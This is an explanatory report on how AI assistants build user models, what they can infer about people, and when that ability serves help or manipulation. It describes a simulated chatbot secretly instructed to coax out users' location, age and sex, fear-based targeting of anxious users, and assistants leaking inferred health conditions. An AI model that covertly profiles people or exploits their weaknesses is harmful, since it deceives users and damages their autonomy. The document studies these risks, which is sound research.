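# User modeling by AI systems: should the ability to infer people's desires and weaknesses be measured and limited?

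## What is a user model, and why can it serve both help and manipulation?

A user model is a computer system's representation of one person, including traits such as age or temperament, preferences such as a vegetarian diet, beliefs and passing moods. Personalization means changing the system's output to fit that model. Search engines and recommendation systems have long personalized their results by selecting from existing items, for instance by ranking one web page above another. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text, which write each reply anew. A user model can therefore change much more than the order of results. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, lists tone, framing, assumptions and normative stance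 among the things that can differ between users.

The main assistants began keeping lasting user models only recently. OpenAI introduced a memory for ChatGPT in early 2024, and Google, Microsoft and Meta had followed by the spring of 2025. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, collected the companies' announcements and found that their promises grew. OpenAI at first offered to save people from repeating information. Fourteen months later, the head of Microsoft AI wrote that Copilot remembers "not just what you said, but who you ...". The products did move in that direction, though Gaertner grants that marketing copy is poor evidence of how a system works.

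An assistant that infers from a few messages that a person is afraid can explain a diagnosis at a pace the person can follow. A company that directs the assistant could use the same inference to sell that person insurance they do not need. Whether companies should measure and limit the inference itself, or only restrict its uses, depends partly on how user models work and partly on what counts as manipulation.

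### From signals to a reply

Some of the information in a user model comes from what people state outright, such as that they have a small child or a bad knee. But many people also reveal things about themselves while asking for help with something else, such as rewriting an email or fixing a program. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, placed the same facts about invented users in conversations with three degrees of directness. At the explicit level, a user says that pollen brings on hay fever every spring. At the incidental level, the user asks for help polishing an email that mentions constant sneezing and a meeting at a tea house instead of the park. At the inferential level, the user describes watery eyes on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that won't cause sleepiness, without ever using the word "allergy". Given the full conversation history, Google's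 Gemini 3.1 Flash later answered a direct question about such facts correctly in 99.5% of explicit cases, 80.9% of inferential ones and only 56.1% of incidental ones.

Other signals come from outside the current conversation. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, standing instructions from the user, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Google's Personal Intelligence uses Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history if the user chooses to connect them (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). When a user asks for restaurants near a hotel, it looks up the booking, the flight's arrival time and the places where the user has eaten before.

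Inference turns these signals into claims about a person, and part of it happens inside the language model during the conversation. The model converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute the next word. If the activations encode who the user seems to be, the reply can depend on that even though nobody has written it down. Researchers first looked for such an encoding with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to predict one attribute from the activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, used probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

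*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated that experiment with a classifier that used no language model, only counts of short runs of words and letters. The classifier scored between 92% and 98% on the same four attributes, because the conversations were synthetic and their wording gave the attributes away. High probe accuracy on such data cannot establish that the language model has formed a picture of its user, but it does not rule this out either.

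Changing the representation is a better test than reading it. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user after each of about 58,000 conversations and prompts. They then trained a small add-on that compresses the relevant part of the activations into 128 numbers, and wrote altered numbers back into the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. It also changed replies. In one example, lowering the inferred income from middle to low shifted travel recommendations toward cheaper options, although the user's text stayed the same. The method is imprecise, since answers about untargeted attributes also flipped 37% of the time, and the models are small by current standards. The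 evidence is still much stronger than that from the probes, because it shows that the reply depends on the represented user.

A model's picture of a user may not match the real person. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether stereotyped cues lead a model to assign users to a demographic group, both when users introduced themselves and after one, three and six further rounds of conversation. Holmov and colleagues built a probe in that style from cues in which users announce a trait. It scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on further announced cues but only about 0.4 on ordinary conversations, so a model's response to a declared trait is a poor guide to what it infers from everyday talk. An assistant can also ask users about themselves, and *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences through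 conversation, though their success varies widely by task.

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) distinguish three things called memory: what the model learned in training, the text it can see during the current exchange (its context), and whatever the application saves for later. Chatting almost never changes what the model learned in training. When an assistant seems to remember someone, the application is sending it the saved notes again with each new message.

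The notes take several forms. ChatGPT's original saved memories were short entries, mostly prompted by a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also written memories based on past chats, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* explained when the company rebuilt the system in June 2026. The process saves details the user never asked it to keep and updates them, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Claude saves individual topics during a conversation and can search old chats on request, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. This kind of search, called retrieval, matters because personal archives are large. Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but a person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude, so Google's system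 selects and condenses what seems relevant to each request.

A user model need not be stored as text. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies three ways user information reaches a model: placing it in the prompt, retrieving it from an external memory, and fine-tuning, which is further training of the model itself. Fine-tuning can store information about a person in a small set of extra weights. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) instead proposes a compact block of learned numbers for each user, on the grounds that text suits exact facts but handles long histories and changing preferences badly, while per-user weights risk damaging the model's general reasoning. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude describe their memory features in terms of text and retrieval. Text is easy to move between systems. In March 2026 Google released a tool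 for pasting memories from another assistant into Gemini, so a profile written by one company's system can be used in another's.

Mistakes persist in the same way. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery on behalf of a friend who loves sponge cake. A system that draws conclusions too readily could infer that the allergy is gone, and that error could shape every later recommendation. Venkatachary lists similar faults in Gemini, such as inferring that a user likes heavy metal from a receipt for tickets bought as a brother's birthday present, or suggesting an anniversary dinner after missing a divorce.

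The last step is use, and systems often don't use the information they store. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory, which preserves information, from the user model, which is whatever user-specific information the system uses in a decision. A stored preference has no effect if no request ever calls it up, and it may not change the reply even if it reaches the model's context. In one example from Feng and colleagues, an assistant correctly records a peanut allergy from an email-polishing request and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. They tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences, and the best systems acted on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they could recite when asked. Adding a dedicated memory system to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raised its share from 16.3% to 54.6%.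 Systems did worst on preferences about health and therapy. The leading models of late 2026 came out after this test and may do better, but the distinction between remembering and using information will still apply.

OpenAI gives an example of how memory can help ChatGPT answer a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist and leaves the user to check compatibility. With memory, it starts from the user's actual camera, housing and lights and recommends one product to buy.

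### Three things that "depth" can mean

A claim that an assistant has a deep picture of its users may refer to what the model can infer, what the product has stored, or what the output is allowed to use. In notation from Li and colleagues, S is everything the system retains about a person, and C is the user-specific state it assembles from S for a particular request. The reply then depends on the request and C. Storage determines how much S contains. Permitted use covers how much of S may enter C and what the system's instructions let the reply do with that information. Neither symbol represents the ability to infer, which the system uses to fill S and can also apply to the live conversation when S is empty.

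User-modeling depth, in the strict sense, is how much a system can correctly infer about a person from given data and how well it predicts that person's reactions. The term is meaningful only when the data are held fixed. A mediocre model with ten years of someone's email may hold more facts about them than an excellent model that has seen three messages, but the excellent model still has greater depth.

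Existing product controls mostly limit storage and use, rather than inference. By default Claude does not store topics such as health, religion or politics, and Anthropic says that some items, including criminal history and immigration status, never go into memory even if the user asks. These rules limit storage, but they don't stop the model from inferring within a conversation that the user sounds ill. Google limits use: it says Gemini should avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but discuss them if the user asks. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option also limits use. OpenAI says it reduces future references to the information but leaves the source in place. OpenAI also warns on the same help page that the memory summary users can inspect does not contain everything ChatGPT may draw on.

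How much an assistant may use what it knows about a user can vary a great deal while its ability to infer and the information it stores stay the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out alternative instructions for an assistant that has a list of the user's memories. Under the ordinary version, the assistant should bring in memories that are clearly relevant and not force the rest. Under the aggressive version, it should always look for a link to the user's life, and leave out a memory only if it is completely unrelated and including it would be actively misleading. Someone comparing the two sets of replies could easily conclude that the second assistant understands people better, when the only difference is a paragraph of instructions.

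A company could therefore report truthfully that its assistant stores nothing about mental health and never raises the subject, even if the underlying model can accurately infer depression from a few lines of text. Anyone who licensed that model could write different instructions and use this ability without the same restrictions. Researchers have studied both how accurate such inferences are and what assistants store in practice.

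### Persuasion, manipulation and vulnerability

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which uses threats and other irresistible incentives. Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. It may bypass the person's reasoning without their noticing, or override it by stirring up a fear or desire they are fully aware of. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but manipulation can also work without any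 falsehood, as in a guilt trip.

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative *outputs* by what they are likely to do to the listener. Many philosophers hold that manipulation must be intentional and covert, but this definition can be applied without first settling whether a language model has intentions. Emotion alone doesn't make a message manipulative, since a sensible decision takes relevant feelings into account. A doctor who says that an untreated infection can kill may frighten a patient and still be giving a reason. Fearmongering, as they use the term, exaggerates or invents the danger.

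The boundary is hard to apply in practice, as the paper acknowledges. It gives the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body, both in pursuit of the same goal. Some of the coach's messages would be easy for a classifier to label one at a time, but many would not.

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the influence itself, because bypassing someone's judgment injures their autonomy whatever happens next. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still end badly. For example, someone persuaded by good reasons to cook a nutritious meal for a child may not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation always causes process harm, even if the outcome is good, as it may well be if the shamed client ends up fitter.

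*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, restates the scheme with a measurable proxy for each harm. It uses propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, as the proxy for process harm, and efficacy, how far the model changes people's beliefs or behavior, as the proxy for outcome harm. In experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so measuring one is not enough to determine the other.

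A vulnerability is a trait or passing state that makes a person easier to influence against their own interest. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of the message among the factors that affect how easily someone is persuaded. Some of these change slowly and could stay in a stored profile for years. Others, such as exhaustion or panic on a given evening, appear only in the conversation, where a system that adjusts its approach with each reply can respond to them.

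El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalization lowest in risk of harm among six mechanisms of AI persuasion, below even politeness and flattery, which they group under trust and rapport. Fitting an argument to its audience is part of arguing well. An adviser who knows that someone has a history of burnout can give them reasons to take a break from work that apply particularly to them. El-Sayed and colleagues add that personalization can make manipulative strategies more effective, giving the example of a person prone to anxiety, who may be easier to manipulate by fearmongering. On this view, a user model does little harm alone but increases the effect of whatever it is combined with. The low ranking covers only personalization by itself, so it doesn't show that the ability to build user models is safe.

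AI companies use the term "dangerous capability" for an ability that could contribute to severe harm. They test models for it and require safeguards above some threshold. The standard examples are helping to make biological weapons and carrying out cyberattacks. Google DeepMind, which calls such a threshold a Critical Capability Level, has reported results on harmful manipulation in its safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. Inference about users is hard to classify because it could contribute to manipulation without itself being manipulation.

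### The same beliefs under two objectives

Basic decision theory makes the dual-use claim precise. Let θ stand for the kind of person the user is, d for the data available to the system, m for a message it could send, r for the person's reaction, and U for the objective, which assigns a value to each reaction. The system sends the message with the highest expected value:

m* = argmax over m of Σ_θ P(θ | d) · Σ_r P(r | m, θ) · U(r)

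The two parts of user-modeling depth are P(θ | d), the system's belief about who the person is, and P(r | m, θ), its belief about how such a person reacts to a given message. Neither part specifies whose interests the system serves, which depends only on U. With the same probabilities, the formula describes help if U rises with the user's own good, and exploitation if U rises with a seller's revenue or a campaign's votes at the user's expense.

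The formula describes what a system does to the extent that its designers, instructions or training push it toward some result, though no assistant literally goes through a list of messages and multiplies. The objective is often mixed. In *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that companies personalize mainly because users want it, but also because it can lengthen sessions and raise the share of users who buy.

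An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. One user in five is anxious, and a seller can use either a factual pitch or a fear-based pitch that exaggerates a danger. The percentages are the shares of users who buy.

| | Anxious users (1 in 5) | Other users (4 in 5) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear-based pitch | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Factual pitch | 20% | 10% | 12% |

The last column weights the groups by size, which gives an overall sales rate of 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% for the fear-based pitch and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12% for the factual one. A seller who knows nothing about individuals therefore does best by sending everyone the fear-based pitch. Knowing exactly which users are anxious raises the rate to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%, because the seller can send them the fear-based pitch and everyone else the factual one.

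Now suppose the seller has a guess that is right 80% of the time for both anxious and calm users. Anxious users then get the fear-based pitch 80% of the time, and 44% of them buy. Calm users usually get the factual pitch, and 9% of them buy. The total is 0.2 × 44% + 0.8 × 9% = 16%, half the gain from perfect knowledge. If the guess has accuracy a, following it sells to 8% + 10% × a of users. At 60% accuracy that is 14%, no better than giving everyone the fear-based pitch, so a guess at or below 60% doesn't help this seller. These figures hold only if the guess is equally accurate for both groups. Calling every user calm is also right 80% of the time, since four users in five are calm, but the seller would then send everyone the factual pitch and sell to 12%.

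Who is harmed depends on what the seller would do without the user model. A seller with perfect knowledge treats most people better than one who frightens everyone, because four users in five now hear facts, and the whole sales gain of four percentage points comes from them. If the seller would otherwise give everyone the factual pitch, perfect knowledge raises sales by six points, all from anxious users, whose rate of buying goes from 20% to 50%. If a rule forbade the fear-based pitch, sales would be 12% whatever the seller knew, so the user model would have no value to the seller.

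The same table can describe a clinic, where the outcome is that a patient follows sound advice. The assistant can explain a diagnosis in two ways. A long explanation that addresses worries one by one replaces the fear-based pitch, and a brief summary replaces the factual pitch. The long explanation works for 50% of anxious patients and 5% of the others, who stop reading, while the summary works for 20% and 10%. If every patient gets the same explanation, at best 14% follow the advice. With perfect knowledge of each patient, 18% do, and with a guess that is right 80% of the time, 16% do. The gains are the same as the seller's because the numbers in the table are the same. If a cap held the accuracy of inference to 80%, the seller would lose two sales per hundred users, and two patients per hundred would ignore advice that they would otherwise have followed.

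The equality comes from using the same table twice, and real tables will differ. Help might need less accuracy than exploitation, for instance because people tend to state what they want help with and conceal what frightens them. A cap on accuracy at the right level would then reduce exploitation more than help. The reverse could equally be true if fear were easy to detect and the right explanation of a diagnosis depended on subtler things. The formula shows only that a limit on accuracy does not inherently restrict the harmful use more than the helpful one.

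A user model does not always have value. If the fear-based pitch sells to 12% of the other users instead of 5%, it beats the factual pitch in both groups and sells to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 12% = 19.6% of users. A seller with perfect knowledge of each user would still send everyone the fear-based pitch, and so would also sell to 19.6%. The two groups still respond very differently, at 50% and 12%, but knowing who belongs to which does not change the seller's decision. Information about a person is useful only where it changes which message is best, so a manipulative message that works on nearly everyone needs no user model. Akbulut and colleagues note that experiments on how much personalization adds to AI persuasion have so far given conflicting results, as one would expect if some audiences resemble the first table and others the second.

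## How much can AI systems infer about a person?

Attribute inference means deducing facts a person has not stated, such as age, income or health, from what they write or do. For years researchers trained a separate program for each attribute, using thousands of labeled texts. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that ordinary language models could infer eight attributes at once without such training. They used 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in forums where people were likely to reveal something personal. Team members read the profiles and recorded the attributes they could infer, searching online in the hardest cases. They then gave the same comments to nine models and had each model make three guesses per attribute.

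GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, matched the human labelers' answer on its first guess in 85.5% of cases and with at least one of its three guesses in 95.2%.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

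Some rows are harder than others. Sex had two options and income had five, location was free text, and a guess of an exact age counted as correct if it was within five years of the label.

The human labeling took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, making it roughly 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster, although some of the speed came from running eight requests in parallel. For privacy, the price per person matters most. Few people would pay $4 to have someone read an ordinary stranger's comments, but at 4 cents per person, profiling everyone on a forum becomes practical.

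GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy applies to only about a quarter of the Reddit users' attributes. With eight attributes for each of 520 people, there were 4,160 to infer, but the test covered only the 1,066 for which a labeler felt at least quite certain of the answer. GPT-4 therefore did well where a careful reader could already find the answer, and its accuracy on the rest is unknown. The labels were also inferences, since nobody asked the Reddit users. When the team labeled part of the data twice, the two readers agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, or 90%. GPT-4's score is so close to that level that even a much better model could improve on it only slightly.

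### From cues to a profile

Suppose someone posts this comment: "On nights again so my mum's doing the school run. Handover overran, my back is killing me and it's toast till payday."

"Mum" points to Britain, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand, and "school run" makes Britain or Ireland the best guess. "School run" also implies a child of about 4 to 11. A parent with a child that age, whose own mother is fit enough to help, is probably in their late twenties to mid-forties. Night shifts, a handover and a sore back suggest nursing or care work, though factory workers and police officers have all three. "Toast till payday" suggests that money is short, unless it is a joke.

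Bayes' rule shows how weak cues like these combine. Say that one adult in twenty works in nursing or care, so the odds before reading the comment are 1 to 19. Suppose that care workers mention night shifts four times as often as other people do, handovers five times as often, and a sore back twice as often. The rule multiplies the odds by each ratio:

odds after reading = 1/19 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 40/19

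That is a probability of 68%, compared with 21% from the best single cue alone. The multiplication assumes that the cues are independent within each group, but they are not, because many people on night shifts also have handovers, whatever their job. If the word "handover" only doubles the odds once the night shift is known, the result falls to 46%. A single strong cue can settle the matter. If a later post mentions slide sheets, which carers use to move patients in bed, and care workers mention them fifty times as often as others, the probability rises from 68% to 99%.

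A language model has learned similar associations from its training text, although it does not carry out this calculation explicitly. Staab and colleagues tested for such associations using American census records. Given a few facts about a person, GPT-4 predicted birthplace, income and sex almost as well as programs trained on about 100,000 of the records.

A model can also use one inference to make another. In an example that Staab and colleagues modeled on real comments, a writer mentions taking the Swiss school-leaving exam and then doing "obligatory RS" before university. RS is military recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is male. The invented comment supports a similar but less certain inference. Most nurses are women, so a model that has guessed "nurse" will probably guess "female" too, which will be wrong whenever the writer is a man.

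In a long posting history, a small share of the posts holds much of the evidence about a person. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that records which posts support each guess, and ran it on 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments. For the typical user, the system cited about 3% of the posts to infer age or sex. A model that saw only the cited posts got 51.9% of the answers right, against 7.5% with the same number of random posts. The system reached 84.6% with the full history, so the other posts also mattered.

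### Newer models and more private facts

The labels in that Reddit data came from tags that users had attached to their own names, which makes them a better standard than a reader's guess. Khan and colleagues also removed comments that directly revealed the answer. Even so, the simple method from 2023, in which a model reads a user's whole history at once, got age and sex right 92.1% of the time with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Some of the failures occurred because seven histories were too long for GPT-4o to read. Models in late 2026 can read far more text at once.

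Larger models tend to be better at inferring personal facts. In the 2023 tests, accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found the same tendency within newer families of small open models, but size did not reliably predict accuracy across families. For example, Gemma-4-12B beat the larger Qwen3-14B. Since the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4 in general, 85% to 90% is probably a low estimate of their accuracy on basic demographic facts, given enough text.

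Health, religion and money trouble are more sensitive than age or sex. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant reveals such facts when it writes to other people on a user's behalf. They gave five recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stored memories of ten invented users. Some memories contained indirect evidence of one of ten sensitive facts, such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, meals and travel. A separate model read only each message and its reply, and made three guesses about the user.

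When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but the reader could still infer it in 16% to 25%, after subtracting the rate of lucky guesses. For example, one hotel request included a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, which is enough to suggest diabetes. Without the privacy instructions, the rates for the five models ranged from 19% to 61%.

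These percentages are not comparable with the Reddit scores, because they depend on how much the assistant reveals as well as on how well the reader guesses, and a case counts as a leak if any one of five replies reveals the fact. They do show that current models can infer private conditions from a few practical details, and that an assistant can reveal such a condition by trying to be helpful. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models inferred personal attributes from images, so a holiday photograph could supply cues just as a comment can.

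### Personality and mood

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and other negative feelings). Researchers measure how well a model's scores correlate with those from a questionnaire the person fills in, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the two scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the model's score falls on the same side of the average as the questionnaire score with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This is 58% for a correlation of 0.25 and 70% for 0.58, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

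Results so far vary widely. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on transcripts from a set of 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25. The models gave nearly the same scores each time they read a transcript, but the scores were not accurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reported correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 for 33 people who each had twenty short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

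The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. Matšenas and colleagues designed theirs to draw out particular traits, for instance by asking whether someone would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Their model also followed up on vague answers. Zhu and colleagues used interviews recorded for other research, a questionnaire with only ten items, and models much weaker than the best of 2025. Matšenas and colleagues' better result is less certain, though, because their study had only 33 participants, most of them young and educated.

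An assistant can ask questions meant to draw out personal information without saying why. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out where users lived, their age and their sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time overall. For sex, it was right 67.9% of the time, only 17.9 percentage points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

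Personality is harder to infer from people's existing chats, which weren't designed to reveal it. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a classifier on them. It predicted traits with up to 60% accuracy, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. Whether 60% is good depends on the number of categories, because random guessing is right half the time with two equally common categories and a third of the time with three. The classifier was built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, so a leading model might well do better with the same chats.

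The most favorable result comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright et al., 2026), which used spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude predicted personality, key behaviors and daily emotions at least as well as the people closest to the participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*. That is impressive for programs that had never met the participants, but friends and relatives often misjudge each other's feelings. Diaries also invite people to say how they feel, while a request for help with a spreadsheet may contain much weaker signs of mood, and moods can change within hours.

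All of these studies judge accuracy against people's own questionnaire answers. People can be wrong about themselves, so a model's inference may sometimes be more accurate than the questionnaire answer but would still lower the correlation.

### Accuracy when the evidence runs out

Benchmarks mostly test inferences that the text supports, but an assistant with little information about a user may fill the gaps with guesses. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and had the models do six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model, whose judgments closely matched those of a human annotator, checked every claim about the person. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims rested on a stereotype or had no basis. This is partly due to the tasks, since nobody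 can describe an apartment from a job and two hobbies without making things up. The rate ranged from 27% on the most concrete task to 59% on the most imaginative.

A claim counted as unsupported even if it happened to match the invented person's full profile, so these figures are not error rates. Asking models to check themselves may not help much in choosing between systems, because the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims in their own output tended to make the most. With only 12 models, though, that pattern could be due to chance.

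In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), eighteen regular ChatGPT users loaded their own chat histories into a tool that inferred their identity, psychology, interests, habits, relationships and goals. They rated 215 of these inferences and judged 77.2% accurate. Some errors came from taking text at face value. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about the participant. In another case, it treated a single request as a habit.

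The 77.2% figure covers far more than demographics and is based on people's actual chats, so it is closer to everyday use than the Reddit scores. But it is a less rigorous measure, because participants chose half of the conclusions themselves for standing out, and a description vague enough to fit most people would also get a high rating. In a study by Matšenas and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's profile as about equally accurate even though the two agreed only moderately, which shows how forgiving such ratings can be.

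### What ChatGPT has stored

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues examined the memory entries, or notes, that ChatGPT keeps about its users. Eighty users requested copies of their data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them for research. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so the true share of requests could be somewhat higher than 4%. The 96% also includes cases where a user plainly stated a fact and ChatGPT saved it.

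Dash and colleagues used a model to label the entries, and it labeled 28% of them as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it. That figure seems to reflect a narrow reading of the law, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. On a broad reading, nearly every note about an account holder would qualify. The 7% of entries in the GDPR's specially protected categories are more informative. Health was the most common of these, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless a user asked. The labels are imprecise, since the model agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

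Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries. Of these, nearly three-quarters recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded emotions. Some were much more intimate, such as one describing a fear of failure, especially over major career decisions.

On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories. Dash and colleagues describe this figure as the share of memories grounded in what users said. The overlap is 47% when each memory is compared only with the message that triggered it. A better measure used a model to check whether each memory followed from the history. The model classified 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One weakly supported memory recorded that a user likes Nirvana after the user had asked for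 similar bands.

So most of ChatGPT's notes were summaries, and a minority were inferences. The notes also covered only part of what the conversations revealed. When Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and applied them to every message, the share of notes with personal data rose from 28% to as much as 35%. The study appeared in February 2026 and covers only the original saved memories, so its percentages may not hold for the system OpenAI rebuilt that June.

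### Can people tell what they are revealing?

People could hold back what they want to keep private if they knew which remarks gave it away. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people know this in a survey of 240 Americans. Each participant read four short texts and rated how likely it was that an AI system could infer each of eight attributes, the same ones as in the 2023 Reddit study. Only one attribute could be inferred from each text. The participants did little better than chance.

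They then learned the answer and tried to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. They succeeded in 28% of cases, and ChatGPT did better at the same task. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective approach, because a cue can survive a change of wording. In the invented comment, replacing "toast till payday" with "living on bread until my wages arrive" would not hide the cue. Leaving out details or making them vaguer worked better.

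The texts were synthetic comments, not the participants' own writing. People might notice more in their own messages, or less, since they know what they meant and may not think about what else the words suggest. Monteiro and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 users who saw conclusions from their own ChatGPT histories wondered how the system could have reached one they had not expected. Most were more curious than upset, but 14 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. On a five-point scale, they rated their comfort with the AI company using such conclusions at 3.75, and with advertisers using them at 2.58.

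### Traits and weaknesses

AI systems have been most accurate at inferring age, sex and location. These facts can help someone commit fraud or identify an anonymous writer, but they are little help in manipulating a particular person because they don't reveal things like what that person fears.

Personality traits are more relevant, but knowing a person's trait doesn't by itself reveal a weakness. The seller in the earlier example knew from the table that anxious users would respond to a fear-based pitch. A real seller would have to find out both who is anxious and whether the pitch works on anxious people. The accuracy figures in this section cover only the first task, P(θ | d) in the earlier formula, and errors in the two tasks add up. If a model identifies anxious users correctly 65% of the time, and only half of anxious people respond to the pitch, many of the people it targets will either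 not be anxious or not respond.

Research can link a trait to a possible weakness. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) compared survey answers from 168 users with 19,930 of their ChatGPT messages. People with high attachment anxiety, a tendency to fear rejection or abandonment, depended more on ChatGPT and engaged with it more emotionally. A company could use that finding to decide which users to encourage to keep talking. But the finding is a group average, and it does not establish that a particular message would work on a particular user.

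A system may not need to infer a weakness if the user has already described it. A dishonest career coach would learn more from the entry about fear of failure than from an accurate neuroticism score, because the entry describes both the fear and the decisions that set it off. People tell assistants about their weaknesses when they want help with them.

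## Do theory-of-mind tests measure this ability?

User-modeling depth includes predicting a person's reactions, which takes some idea of what the person believes and wants at that moment. Psychologists call the ability to work this out theory of mind. They have tested it in children since the 1980s, and researchers now give language models many of the same tests. Most of these tests measure something narrower than the ability to manipulate people, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model could do so.

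### The false-belief task

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. To answer correctly, a child has to keep Sally's belief separate from what the child knows. In a second-order version, the child has to work out a belief about a belief, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look.

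In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass written versions of this task. But the classic stories and their answers are widely available online, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so they are probably in most models' training data. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3 passed the standard stories but failed when small details changed. Later researchers, including James Strachan and colleagues in 2024, compared models with people on larger sets of tests, and the models have often done as well or better.

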